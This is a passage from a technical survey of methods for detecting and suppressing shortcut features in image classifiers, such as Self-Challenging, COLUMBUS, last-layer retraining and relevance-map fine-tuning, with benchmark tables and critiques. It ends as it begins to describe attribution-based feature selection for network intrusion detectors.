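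The user still has to decide what to change. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) avoids this choice by removing each of the patches, called tokens, into which a vision transformer divides an image, one at a time. This takes 196 evaluations for an image of 14 by 14 patches. The method suits a tag that fits into one patch. But removing one patch of a blurred background leaves the rest of the blur, and if two tags are each enough for the prediction, removing either one alone changes nothing. Testing every pair of patches would take another 19,110 evaluations.

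Masking larger regions may also miss shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays from this kind of test, but no such evidence from a glaucoma classifier's accuracy on masked eye photographs. That classifier may still have used the wrong feature in the correct region, as did the X-ray network that averaged brightness inside the mask.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) identifies shortcuts by name instead of by location in vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a text. Another model captions every image in a collection, and software extracts the objects, descriptions and settings that the captions mention. The method then compares how often each one occurs among the top-ranked images for a query and in the whole collection. For the query "person", the share of pictures showing Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher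 among one model's top-ranked images than in the whole collection. The researchers checked 15 such associations on a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction.

The captions can be biased without reversing the result. If the captioner mentions a feature with probability $\alpha$ when it is present and $\beta$ when it is absent, then on average

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

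With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true difference of 20 points appears as 14 points. But if captions never mention blur, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, and so is the observed difference. Parent and colleagues can find shortcuts that nobody anticipated, provided that a captioner can describe them.

Other recent work looks for shortcuts inside the network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces which internal features contribute to a prediction. It found the shortcut in all seven ImageNet classes it examined, such as graffiti for freight cars, but earlier work had already reported these shortcuts, and the analysis started from images that contained them. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search and found shortcuts for hummingbirds as well as freight cars. It defines a shortcut as a feature that the model relies on but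 that rarely occurs with the class in an unbiased environment. Applying that definition requires some knowledge of the unbiased environment, which the model's internal features alone do not provide.

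## From photographs to sketches by muting the strongest features

Even when nobody can name the shortcut, training can suppress the features the model relies on most. Ross and colleagues' find-another-explanation procedure does this over a series of models and leaves an expert to choose among them. Representation Self-Challenging, which Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, instead suppresses these features at every training step. It produces a single model and needs no masks, expert or record of which source each image came from. The method aims to make the network learn several features of each class, in the hope that some will still be useful in the target distribution.

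### One training step on a 7 by 7 grid

Most of their tests use ResNet18, which turns an image into 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells before the final classifier. There are therefore 49 positions in the image, with 512 numbers at each. If $z$ stands for all these numbers and $y$ for the score of the correct class, a training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g = \partial y/\partial z$ and average it over the 512 maps, which gives one value $\bar g_i$ for each cell $i$.
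2. Find the threshold $q$ that separates the top $p$ percent of cells, and set those cells to zero: $\tilde z = m \odot z$, where $m_i = 0$ if $\bar g_i \ge q$ and 1 otherwise.
3. Predict the class again from $\tilde z$, and update the whole network to reduce the loss on that prediction.

When $p$ is one third, the method mutes 16 of the 49 cells. Suppose the network recognises an elephant mainly by its head and trunk, and these cover the 16 cells with the largest gradients. The second step sets 16 × 512 = 8,192 numbers to zero and keeps the other 16,896. The network then has to recognise the elephant from its legs, its back and the background. If the background predicts the label, this step can teach the network to use it as a shortcut.

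A second variant averages the gradient over the 49 cells and mutes the top third of the 512 maps everywhere in the image. The full method chooses between the two variants at random and leaves about two thirds of the images in each batch unchanged. It mutes nothing at test time.

Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, points out a problem with muting cells that Huang and colleagues do not mention in their paper. ResNet averages each map over its 49 cells before the final classifier. If the classifier gives map $k$ the weight $w_k$, then

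$$y = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} z_i^k + b, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i^k} = \frac{w_k}{49}.$$

The gradient is the same in every cell, so there is no top third to mute. The published code avoids this by taking the gradients from an earlier layer. Under the formula, the second variant mutes the maps with the largest classifier weights for the correct class, even if they respond to nothing in the image.

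### The generalisation bound

Huang and colleagues support the method with a bound on the final classifier, treating the features as fixed. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{\text{source}}(\hat\theta) - L_{\text{target}}(\theta^\star) \le \big(2\xi(p)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\log(2|\Theta|) + \log(2/\delta)\big)}{n}}.$$

Here $L$ is the error rate, $\hat\theta$ is the trained classifier, $\theta^\star$ is the best classifier the method could learn from the source, $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible classifiers and $n$ is the number of training examples. The quantity $\xi(p)$ limits how much muting can change the error of $\theta^\star$. The bound is 20% larger when $\xi$ is 0.1 than when it is zero.

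The bound rests on three assumptions. First, there are two classes and finitely many classifiers. Second, the same classifier is best in every distribution, which holds if the features have the same relation to the label everywhere. Third, every distribution contains the same core features, and the variation in the other features averages out.

Taken alone, the formula implies that muting nothing is best, because $\xi(0)$ is zero. The argument for muting comes from the proof, where Huang and colleagues use the effect of muting as a proxy for the difference between distributions. This is reasonable if the muted features are the ones that vary between source and target, but the method cannot check whether they are.

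A second result is that, if muting raises the loss and the learning rate is small, each training step narrows the gap between the loss with muting and the loss without it. On the image collection used for most of the tests, the gap shrank steadily after the first pass through the data. This shows that the classifier becomes less sensitive to muting, but not that the remaining features are stable.

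### Results on four styles of picture

That collection, PACS, has 9,991 images of seven classes, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18 models on each style when it was left out of training.

| Training | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Photographs | Average |
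|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.0% | 73.9% | 70.6% | 96.3% | 79.9% |
| Muting at random | 79.6% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Muting the highest activations | 81.0% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 96.1% | 82.9% |
| Self-Challenging | 83.4% | 80.3% | 80.9% | 96.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-Challenging, repeated by Schmidt | 80.4% | 77.5% | 80.8% | 93.7% | 83.1% |

Muting features at random accounted for 1.3 points of the 5.2-point gain, so most of the gain came from choosing which features to mute. The gain was largest on sketches, the only style without colour, where a network that relies on colour or texture has little information to use. Accuracy on photographs did not improve.

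Schmidt ran the published code five times for each target style and got an average of 83.1%, two points below the original figure. The improvement on sketches was almost the same as in the original, while results for the other three styles were 2 to 3 points lower.

The amount of muting also affects accuracy. In tests that muted only cells, average accuracy on the held-out styles was 82.0% when $p$ was two thirds, 84.0% when it was a third and 82.8% when it was about 14%. Huang and colleagues used these results to choose their final settings, so their choice depended partly on labels from the target.

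### Corrupting the pixels as well

In *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption*, Frikha, Krompaß and Tresp (2021) argue that muting only the last feature maps is not enough, because the pixels of the elephant's trunk are still in the image and the network can learn to detect them again with other features. Their method, COLUMBUS, therefore corrupts the image itself as well as the intermediate layers.

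At each step, COLUMBUS picks a level of the network at random and computes a relevance map for it, using either input gradients or a combination of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. It then corrupts the most relevant part. It can make pixels black, randomise them, blur them, or change them in the direction that most increases the loss, and it sets features in later layers to zero. The corrupted share starts at zero and grows during the first half of training, so that the network has learned some features before the method starts removing them.

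Schmidt's own method, DivCAM, still works on the last layer but replaces the gradient with a Grad-CAM map, which multiplies each feature map's average gradient by its activation. Suppose that in one cell, one feature map has an average gradient of 2 and an activation of 0, while another has an average gradient of 1 and an activation of 5. The first contributes nothing despite its larger gradient, and the second contributes 5. DivCAM mutes the cells with the highest total contribution, and only in images the network already classifies confidently. In Schmidt's examples, the map for a giraffe first highlights the neck, then the overall shape, and finally the torso. DivCAM's average accuracy on PACS with ResNet18 was 84.1%, a point above his repeat of Self-Challenging.

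*CHALLENGER* (Tomani and Cremers, 2022) uses LRP to rank the inputs and then changes either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones. It subtracts a fixed value from these inputs in a quarter of each batch, adds a fixed value to them in another quarter and leaves the rest unchanged. It also computes some of the LRP maps for wrong classes to which the network assigns a high probability.

The gains were largest when data were scarce. With only 30 handwritten digits for training, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 71.1%. On the full CIFAR10 it rose from 80.0% to 81.1%, and on Reuters news articles from 60.2% to 67.4%. Changing randomly chosen inputs instead helped little or not at all. The network trained on 30 digits also learned more varied filters, with an average similarity of 0.072 instead of 0.106. Tomani and Cremers tested only on data from the training distribution, so their results show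 that the method reduces overfitting, but not whether it helps under distribution shift.

### Self-Challenging against well-tuned ordinary training

Gains like those on PACS depend on how good the baseline is. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for comparing methods. The researchers gave nine algorithms the same networks, image augmentation and tuning effort on seven datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and target domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

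Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, and the best of the eight specialised methods averaged 67.2%. No method beat the ordinary average by more than a point, however the researchers chose the settings. On four collections, ordinary training with a larger network (ResNet50), strong augmentation and careful tuning also beat the best published results the researchers had found. On PACS it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method.

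Self-Challenging was not among the nine, but Schmidt added it and DivCAM to DomainBed, where Frikha and colleagues also tested COLUMBUS on three collections. Of the collections not yet described, Office-Home contains photographs and other pictures of objects, Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles. The table also includes CORAL, an older method that matches the means and covariances of features from different sources.

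| Training | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% |
| Self-Challenging | 77.1% | 85.2% | 65.5% | 46.6% | 38.9% |
| DivCAM | 77.8% | 85.4% | 65.2% | 48.0% | 40.7% |
| CORAL | 78.8% | 86.2% | 68.7% | 47.6% | 41.5% |
| COLUMBUS | 79.2% | 86.5% | 68.5% | – | – |

Self-Challenging averages 62.7% over the five collections, slightly below the 63.3% of ordinary training, and DivCAM averages 63.4%. In Huang and colleagues' own tests on PACS with ResNet50, Self-Challenging scored 87.8% and ordinary training 83.3%. That lead disappears in DomainBed, where ordinary training scores about two points higher than in those tests and Self-Challenging almost three points lower.

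COLUMBUS does better, averaging 78.1% on its three collections, against 76.5% for ordinary training and 75.9% for Self-Challenging. Frikha and colleagues say its lead over Self-Challenging confirms that corrupting the pixels is crucial. But their loss also contains a term that aligns the sources much as CORAL does, and CORAL alone averages 77.9%, or 76.9% when they reran it with the same random seeds as COLUMBUS. Corrupting relevant features may therefore have added between 0.2 and 1.2 points. They did not test COLUMBUS without the alignment term, which would have isolated the effect of the corruption.

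### Choosing settings without target data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing a model's settings. The first uses held-out images from the sources. The second trains on all the sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. The third uses labelled images from the target, and they do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

Their coloured digits show why this choice matters. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. A digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in all three collections, while its colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one collection, 80% in another and 10% in the third. If the third is the target, a model that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on the two sources, compared with 75% for a model that uses only shape. Choosing by source accuracy therefore favours the colour model, which is right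 just 10% of the time in the target. Holding out more source images would only make this wrong choice more certain.

Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every source, scored 51.8% on these digits when the researchers chose settings with source images, and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they chose settings with target images, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%, so the method's advantage of about 12 points depended on how the settings were chosen. On the wildlife photographs, choosing settings with target images instead of source images raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 5.5 points, more than the gap between most pairs of methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a procedure for choosing its settings is incomplete.

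For Self-Challenging, this setting is $p$. Huang and colleagues expect a smaller $p$ to give a lower training error and a larger $p$ to give a smaller gap between training and test error, so choosing $p$ by source accuracy probably leads to too little muting. The stronger baseline seems to explain at least as much of the lost lead. When Schmidt chose settings with target images, Self-Challenging averaged 64.3%, but ordinary training also improved, to 65.0%. Schmidt also found that tuning the learning-rate schedule of any method helped more than switching to a better method.

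Little had changed by 2026, judging by Medina and colleagues' remark about how strong ordinary training is. The more recent gains on VLCS from learned masks and adversarial training are hard to compare with DomainBed's results, because the two groups that reported them trained on one collection at a time.

### Retraining only the last layer

All the muting methods assume that ordinary training learns the easiest features but never properly learns the rest. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue instead, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, that networks usually do learn the stable features but the final layer weights them incorrectly.

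Their main evidence comes from Waterbirds, a collection of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds have the matching background. An ordinary network classified 73.8% of images correctly in the group where it did worst. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. Even a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94.0%. The networks could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds had more influence on their predictions.

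The remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network and replaces its last layer. The new layer learns from a small set of images with equal numbers from every group, so the background no longer predicts the bird. A penalty on the weights discourages the use of unnecessary features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this with ten balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights.

They also tested the method on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the training photographs show blond men. The table compares the method with GroupDRO, which uses group labels for the whole training set.

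| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

The new layer raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by about 4 points. On two text datasets, it raised worst-group accuracy by 9 and 15 points.

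In the earlier example with S and B, muting B in some of the training examples would leave the best weights unchanged, while retraining on data where B agrees with the label half the time would reduce B's weight to zero. Muting can help a network learn a feature it has missed, but it does not penalise reliance on a shortcut as training on balanced data does. Balancing the data requires someone to know the shortcut and label the groups, so its gains are not directly comparable with those of Self-Challenging, which uses no such labels.

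Kirichenko and colleagues also found cases where retraining the last layer is not enough. They made images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and the digit predicted the label perfectly in training. Ordinary networks relied entirely on the digit and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new classifier trained on the same features could still classify the bottom half well when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a photograph of a car or truck. With the photographs, the network had not learned the harder feature well enough, which muting is meant to prevent.

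Texture is another example. When an object's shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ImageNet network follows the shape 21% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81%. The Waterbirds results may also make the diagnosis look more accurate than it is, because the researchers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which had already learned a lot about objects. But they got similar results on other data without pretraining, including on the two-part images with digits and clothing.

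The diagnosis also applies to data without a planted shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues cite concurrent work by Rosenfeld and colleagues (2022), who found that ordinary training also learns good features for domain generalisation, and that a last layer trained on the target can achieve strong results. A direct test of Self-Challenging would be to train a last layer on labelled sketches from PACS, once on top of a self-challenged network and once on top of an ordinary one. If muting teaches new features, the last layer should work better on the self-challenged network.

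## Vision models steered towards the object in the image

One remedy for a network that recognises objects but gives too much weight to their surroundings is to fine-tune it on its own attribution maps. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, tried this on seven vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. The original models made mistakes such as classifying a lemon on grass as a golf ball and a bus in snow as a snowplough. Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, each with a mask of the object.

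### Three losses and 1,500 images

The attribution map comes from the transformer's attention layers, where each patch of the image draws information from the others. For each layer, the method multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for the class score, sets negative products to zero and averages over the layer's parallel attention heads to get a matrix $\bar A$. It starts with $R$ as the identity matrix and applies the update $R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$ layer by layer. The model predicts from a special classification token, whose row in $R$ gives the relevance of each patch.

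Let $R$ now stand for that map, with values up to 1, and let the mask $S$ be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. If $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$, the three losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(R\odot(1-S),\,0\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(R\odot S,\,1\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = -\log\max_k p_k,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Training minimises $0.8\,(2\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} + 0.3\mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$.

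The background loss pushes relevance outside the object towards 0. The foreground loss pushes relevance on the object towards 1, because some models relied on only a few patches of it. With these weights, a relevance of 0.5 adds almost seven times as much to the loss on a background patch as on an object patch. Chefer and colleagues kept the foreground loss weak because it rewards equal relevance everywhere on the object, while a good classifier may need to rely mostly on a distinctive part.

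Neither of these losses depends on whether the prediction is right. A network could produce a perfect map while its class scores drift, and with only 1,500 images this could undo much of what it learned from the full collection. The confidence loss counters this by raising the probability of whichever class the model currently predicts. It needs no labels, but it reinforces any mistakes the model makes on the fine-tuning images.

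Chefer and colleagues write that accuracy "plummets" without the confidence loss, but their tests show a milder effect. The ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, fell from 81.5% to 80.3% with the full method and to 77.8% without the confidence loss. DeiT-B, which has a different training recipe, lost no accuracy when the confidence loss was removed.

### Gains on unusual photographs

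The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the seven models. ImageNet-v2 is a newer test set that closely resembles the original. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that mislead classifiers. ObjectNet shows real objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions.

| Test images | Masks drawn by people | Automatic masks |
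|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-v2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-A | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The automatic masks came from TokenCut, which uses a transformer trained without labels to locate the main object. They worked as well as the human masks, so the method needs no manual annotation. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B gained 8.1 points both on the 500 classes used for fine-tuning and on the classes it had not seen in fine-tuning, which suggests that it learned to rely more on objects and less on backgrounds in general.

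Accuracy improved least on sketches. Chefer and colleagues suggest this is because sketches and art often have a plain background or none, so there is little misleading context to ignore. Tests on ViT-B fit this explanation, since removing the background loss lowered accuracy by five points on ImageNet-A but barely changed it on sketches. Self-Challenging, by contrast, improved accuracy most on sketches, perhaps because muting the strongest features can also reduce reliance on colour or texture within the object.

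The maps and the accuracy improved together more clearly here than in the chest X-ray experiments. The overlap between map and object rose in all seven models. The two DeiT models, whose maps already fitted the objects best, improved least in both overlap and ImageNet-A accuracy.

### Which loss produced the gains

Chefer and colleagues compared their method with the gradient penalty and GradMask, and also removed or replaced each of their own losses. These are the results for ViT-B.

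| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 16.0% | 35.1% |
| GradMask | 81.8% | 17.5% | 36.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 81.9% | 18.9% | 38.1% |
| Full method | 80.3% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| Without background loss | 81.5% | 19.1% | 39.7% |
| Without foreground loss | 80.2% | 24.1% | 41.8% |
| Without confidence loss | 77.8% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| True labels instead of confidence | 81.7% | 21.5% | 40.3% |

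The older penalties preserved accuracy on ImageNet but gained much less elsewhere. This comparison probably understates what they can do. Their inventors applied them throughout training, but Chefer and colleagues had to adapt them for fine-tuning because training large transformers from scratch was too expensive. They also struggled to tune the penalties and to get the background term to converge. Input gradients are less reliable in transformers, so the choice of attribution method may explain part of the gap.

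The background loss accounted for most of the gain on ImageNet-A, but 4.6 of the 7.1 points gained on ObjectNet remained without it. No test used the confidence loss alone or masks of the wrong region, so it is unclear how much of those 4.6 points depended on the maps. The version with true labels kept most of the gains without any drop in accuracy on ImageNet, so some of the full method's drop there came from the confidence loss rather than from relying less on the background.

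### Outlines drawn by people

In these experiments, the mask determines what the attribution map should highlight. Other methods differ mainly in who or what supplies that target.

In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2021) used object outlines drawn by people. They first trained a network to distinguish computer graphics from photographs, and its maps showed that it did so mainly by the background. This suggested that a classifier should rely on the object to work on both kinds of image.

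They then trained a ResNet-50 to recognise ten classes in about 25,000 photographs. Every fifth epoch, the method computes a Grad-CAM map for each image. If the peak of the map is on the object, a mask keeps all cells with positive relevance, including any in the background. If the peak is elsewhere, the mask keeps only the object. The method multiplies the network's activations by the mask before the network makes its prediction. The other four epochs use ordinary training.

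The tests used six kinds of image absent from training: graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. Accuracy improved on all six. The average relative gain was 2.56%, which is little more than one percentage point because average accuracy was about 51%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at about 62%. Zunino and colleagues argue that masking at every step would make the network ignore context completely and perform worse on both source and target images, but they give no figures for this.

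They also asked 190 crowd workers which maps better explained the presence of the object. The workers preferred the new maps for 887 of 1,321 images. But the researchers had chosen those images because the new maps scored better on an automatic measure, so the result is weak evidence about the maps in general.

### Masks learned alongside the classifier

Hong and colleagues let a second network, the masker, choose the region. If $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class and $M$ is the mask, the masker minimises

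$$\Big(f_y(x\odot M) - f_y\big(x\odot(1-M)\big) - 1\Big)^2 + 10\,\|M\|_1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}.$$

If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 from the marked region and 0.2 from the rest, the first term is 0.09. The other terms favour small masks with smooth edges.

The masker learns only from the classifier's confidence. If the classifier recognises cows by grass, a mask of the grass scores well, and training then aligns the classifier's map with the grass. The classifier also trains alone during a warm-up phase before the masker is added, which gives it time to learn such a shortcut. Four volunteers compared the learned masks with those of a general segmentation model and preferred the learned ones in 149 cases and the others in 115, so the learned masks were better overall but not consistently.

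For outputs and labels between −1 and 1 and an unchanged distribution of labels, the bound that Hong and colleagues give on the change in squared error is

$$\big|\text{MSE}_T - \text{MSE}_S\big| \le 4\,\big|\mathbb{E}_T[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_S[f(x)]\big|.$$

This bound can't hold in general, because it compares only average outputs. Suppose the correct value is always 0, and a model outputs 0 on every source image but +1 or −1 equally often on target images. Its average output is 0 on both sets, so the bound allows no change in error, but its squared error rises from 0 to 1.

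A corrected version compares pairs of images. Let $x_S$ and $x_T$ show the same object on different backgrounds, with the same label $y$. Then

$$(f(x_T)-y)^2 - (f(x_S)-y)^2 = \big(f(x_T)-f(x_S)\big)\big(f(x_T)+f(x_S)-2y\big).$$

The last factor is at most 4 in size, so the error changes by at most four times the average of $|f(x_T)-f(x_S)|$. A model that ignores the background gives both images the same output, so its error doesn't change. An accurate mask helps because training can remove the dependence on the background without removing part of the object.

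They also show that if a mask is too small, leaving out part of the object cannot lower the lowest error that any model can reach in the source, and raises it if that part adds information about the label. By the same argument, ignoring the background raises this error if the background adds information about the label that the object does not.

### Parts named by a language model

A map of the whole object does not show which parts of it matter. *TIDE* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) used the language model GPT-3.5 to list distinctive parts of each class, such as a cat's whiskers, ears and eyes. An image generator then produced one example of each class, and the generator's internal attention maps showed where each part was. *TIDE* located the same parts in the training images by matching the generator's features between those images and the generated example. It kept only the parts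 that an ordinary classifier already relied on to some extent.

The method trains a network to predict the class and its parts, and adds two losses. An alignment loss penalises differences between the network's Grad-CAM map for each part and the generated map. A contrastive loss, applied to the features inside the generated maps, brings the features of, say, an eye closer to those of the same eye in an altered copy of the image, and pushes them away from the features of other parts.

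The network also checks its predictions. It stores the average features of each part and compares them with what it finds in a new image. If it predicts a guitar but finds nothing that resembles strings or knobs, it covers the region that led to the prediction and tries again, up to ten times.

Agarwal and colleagues trained on one style of PACS at a time and tested on the other three, adding the components one by one.

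| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class labels only | 49.4% |
| Part labels added | 49.7% |
| Map alignment added | 49.9% |
| Contrastive loss added | 73.7% |
| Checking and correction added | 80.0% |

Aligning the maps added only 0.2 points. Almost all of the improvement during training came with the contrastive loss, which uses the generated maps to choose which features to compare. This loss also introduced altered copies of the images, including some reduced to their edges, which look rather like sketches. The table does not show how much those copies would have helped without the maps.

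The final check uses attribution more directly. When the network was trained on photographs and tested on sketches, the check flagged 27.8% of its predictions and left the other 72.2% unchanged. Of the unchanged predictions, 93.8% were correct. Judging from the overall figures, about a quarter of the flagged predictions were right before correction, and 52.5% were right afterwards. Correction raised overall accuracy from 74.8% to 82.3%.

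On VLCS, average accuracy rose from 59.1% with ordinary training to 77.1%. Hong and colleagues report 64.6% for ordinary training on the same task with the same size of network. This 5.5-point difference between baselines is too small to explain the 18-point gain, although DomainBed showed that weak baselines can inflate gains. However, the language model and the image generator add a lot of outside knowledge that ordinary training lacks.

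### A second classifier for the nuisance

Medina and colleagues specify which regions the map should avoid (those their shortcut classifier uses) rather than which it should show. Their results depended heavily on how they measured similarity between the two classifiers' maps. On the hard version of the synthetic dog pictures, their best variant had a worst-group accuracy of 66.3%, while another that differed only in this measure got 38.0%.

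The best measure there, negative mean absolute error, penalises overlap between the label map and the shortcut's map, but it also encourages the main classifier to use everything the shortcut classifier ignores. Suppose an image has four cells and the shortcut's map is (1, 1, 0, 0). The label maps (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both avoid the shortcut, but the second gets a better score because it differs from the shortcut's map in every cell.

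This works best when the label and the shortcut occupy different parts of the image. On CelebA, the label (hair colour) and the shortcut (gender) both involve the hair and face. Worst-group accuracy was 82.6% with the strict measure and 84.1% with cosine similarity, which tolerates partial overlap. GroupDRO also reached 84.1%, without using maps, and it did better on the easy version of the dog pictures (90.3% compared with 88.1%).

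On the hard dog pictures, the method's best variant beat GroupDRO by 11.9 points in the worst group with ResNet-50, but by only 2.8 points with ConvNeXt, a stronger and more recent architecture. Its lead over ordinary training grew from 11.4 points with ResNet-50 to 16.0 with ConvNeXt. Computing the maps roughly doubled training time.

### A teacher's map for a robot car

In simulated driving, Yao and colleagues take the target from a teacher model's DeepLIFT map. The teacher outputs commands for the left and right wheels, so the map sums the absolute relevance for both. The method alters the pixels that the map does not protect by changing the strength of each frequency in the image but keeping the phases, which preserve the positions of edges.

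The new model, or student, first learns basic driving on unaltered images. The alterations start once its average reward passes a threshold and then grow gradually. From then on, a further loss penalises relevance in regions that the teacher's map marks as unimportant.

The benefit was clearest on Map 3, one of the two simulated tracks absent from training. With obstacles, the student covered an average distance of 11.0, compared with 8.3 for the teacher and 4.1 for a model trained without visual variation. The student's distance hardly varied between runs, while the teacher's varied widely.

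On the other new track, Map 1, the three models covered similar distances in lane following: 11.4 for the student, 10.5 for the teacher and 10.9 for the model without variation. The student strayed more than twice as far from the centre of its lane as either of the others. Part of its extra distance may come from taking a wider line, since driving 0.05 units further out on a closed circuit adds about 0.3 units per lap.

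Yao and colleagues also report that the student travelled further and earned more reward on physical tracks, without any training on real images. They tested one trained model per method, in ten runs per track. The small spread between the student's runs shows that it drives consistently, but not that training another student would give the same result.

### When the background is worth keeping

The background often carries useful information, though most of these methods treat it as a distraction. Boats are usually on water, and a blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a cow. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), removing the natural context lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points across models. When only the background was left, six representative models still predicted the right class 13.3% of the time on average.

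The background probably adds less information than the 12 to 16 points suggest, since an object on a neutral background is an unusual input for a model trained on natural photographs. Chefer and colleagues' networks lost less than a point on ImageNet after fine-tuning, but the loss functions only discouraged them from using the background and did not remove it from the images.

*ContextShift* (2026) varied how strongly objects and backgrounds go together and tested object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them. Detection was best when this association was moderate and got worse towards both extremes, so more typical backgrounds do not always help. The detectors mostly failed by proposing fewer objects, not by becoming less confident in the ones they found.

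Steering is worthwhile only if backgrounds are misleading often enough. With human masks, Chefer and colleagues' method lost 0.8 points on ImageNet and gained 5.0 on ObjectNet. In a mixture of the two, the gains outweigh the losses once ObjectNet images make up more than about 14% (0.8/5.8) of the total. A model that will be used almost only on images like its training data is therefore better without steering.

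In Chefer and colleagues' tests, some classes with small objects improved considerably, while classes that depend on context often did worse. Pool tables were among the most affected classes in ImageNet-A. Photographs of them tend to have something else in the foreground, and a mask of the most prominent object is the wrong target when the label refers to something behind it. The fine-tuned model labelled the foreground object instead, and in one image it labelled a hat as a bucket.

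Two related papers use both the object and its background. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) finds that suppressing the background lowers accuracy on familiar data, and instead models the object on its own before combining the result with a prediction that uses context. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) also locates and recognises the object first, and finds that adding context afterwards improves accuracy on familiar data without making the model less robust to changes of background.

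## Detecting attacks on one computer network and then another

Selecting features by attribution is very easy on tabular data because removing a feature only means deleting its column, whereas removing the background from a photograph requires a mask. Researchers often use this method in intrusion detection, or spotting attacks in a computer network's traffic.

Most of these detectors work from flows. A flow is a summary of the packets that share a source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol. The destination port is a number that identifies which service on the receiving machine a packet is for. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (Guerra-Manzanares and Huang, 2026) describes three common tools that turn raw traffic into flow records. Typical columns are the flow's duration, the number and size of its packets in each direction, and how the connection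 opened and closed.

The data usually come from a testbed, a network on which researchers stage attacks so that they know the correct labels. Suppose all the password-guessing attacks in a testbed target port 22, the usual port for remote login, and the simulated users rarely log in remotely. A detector trained on these data can learn to treat traffic to port 22 as an attack. It would then raise constant false alarms at a company whose administrators use port 22 all day, and it could miss password guessing aimed at any other port.

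### Train, rank, cut, retrain

The common procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on all the features.
2. Compute SHAP values for $n$ records and average their sizes, which gives feature $j$ the importance $I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|\phi_j(x_i)|$.
3. Keep the $k$ features with the highest importance.
4. Retrain on those features and test on held-out records.

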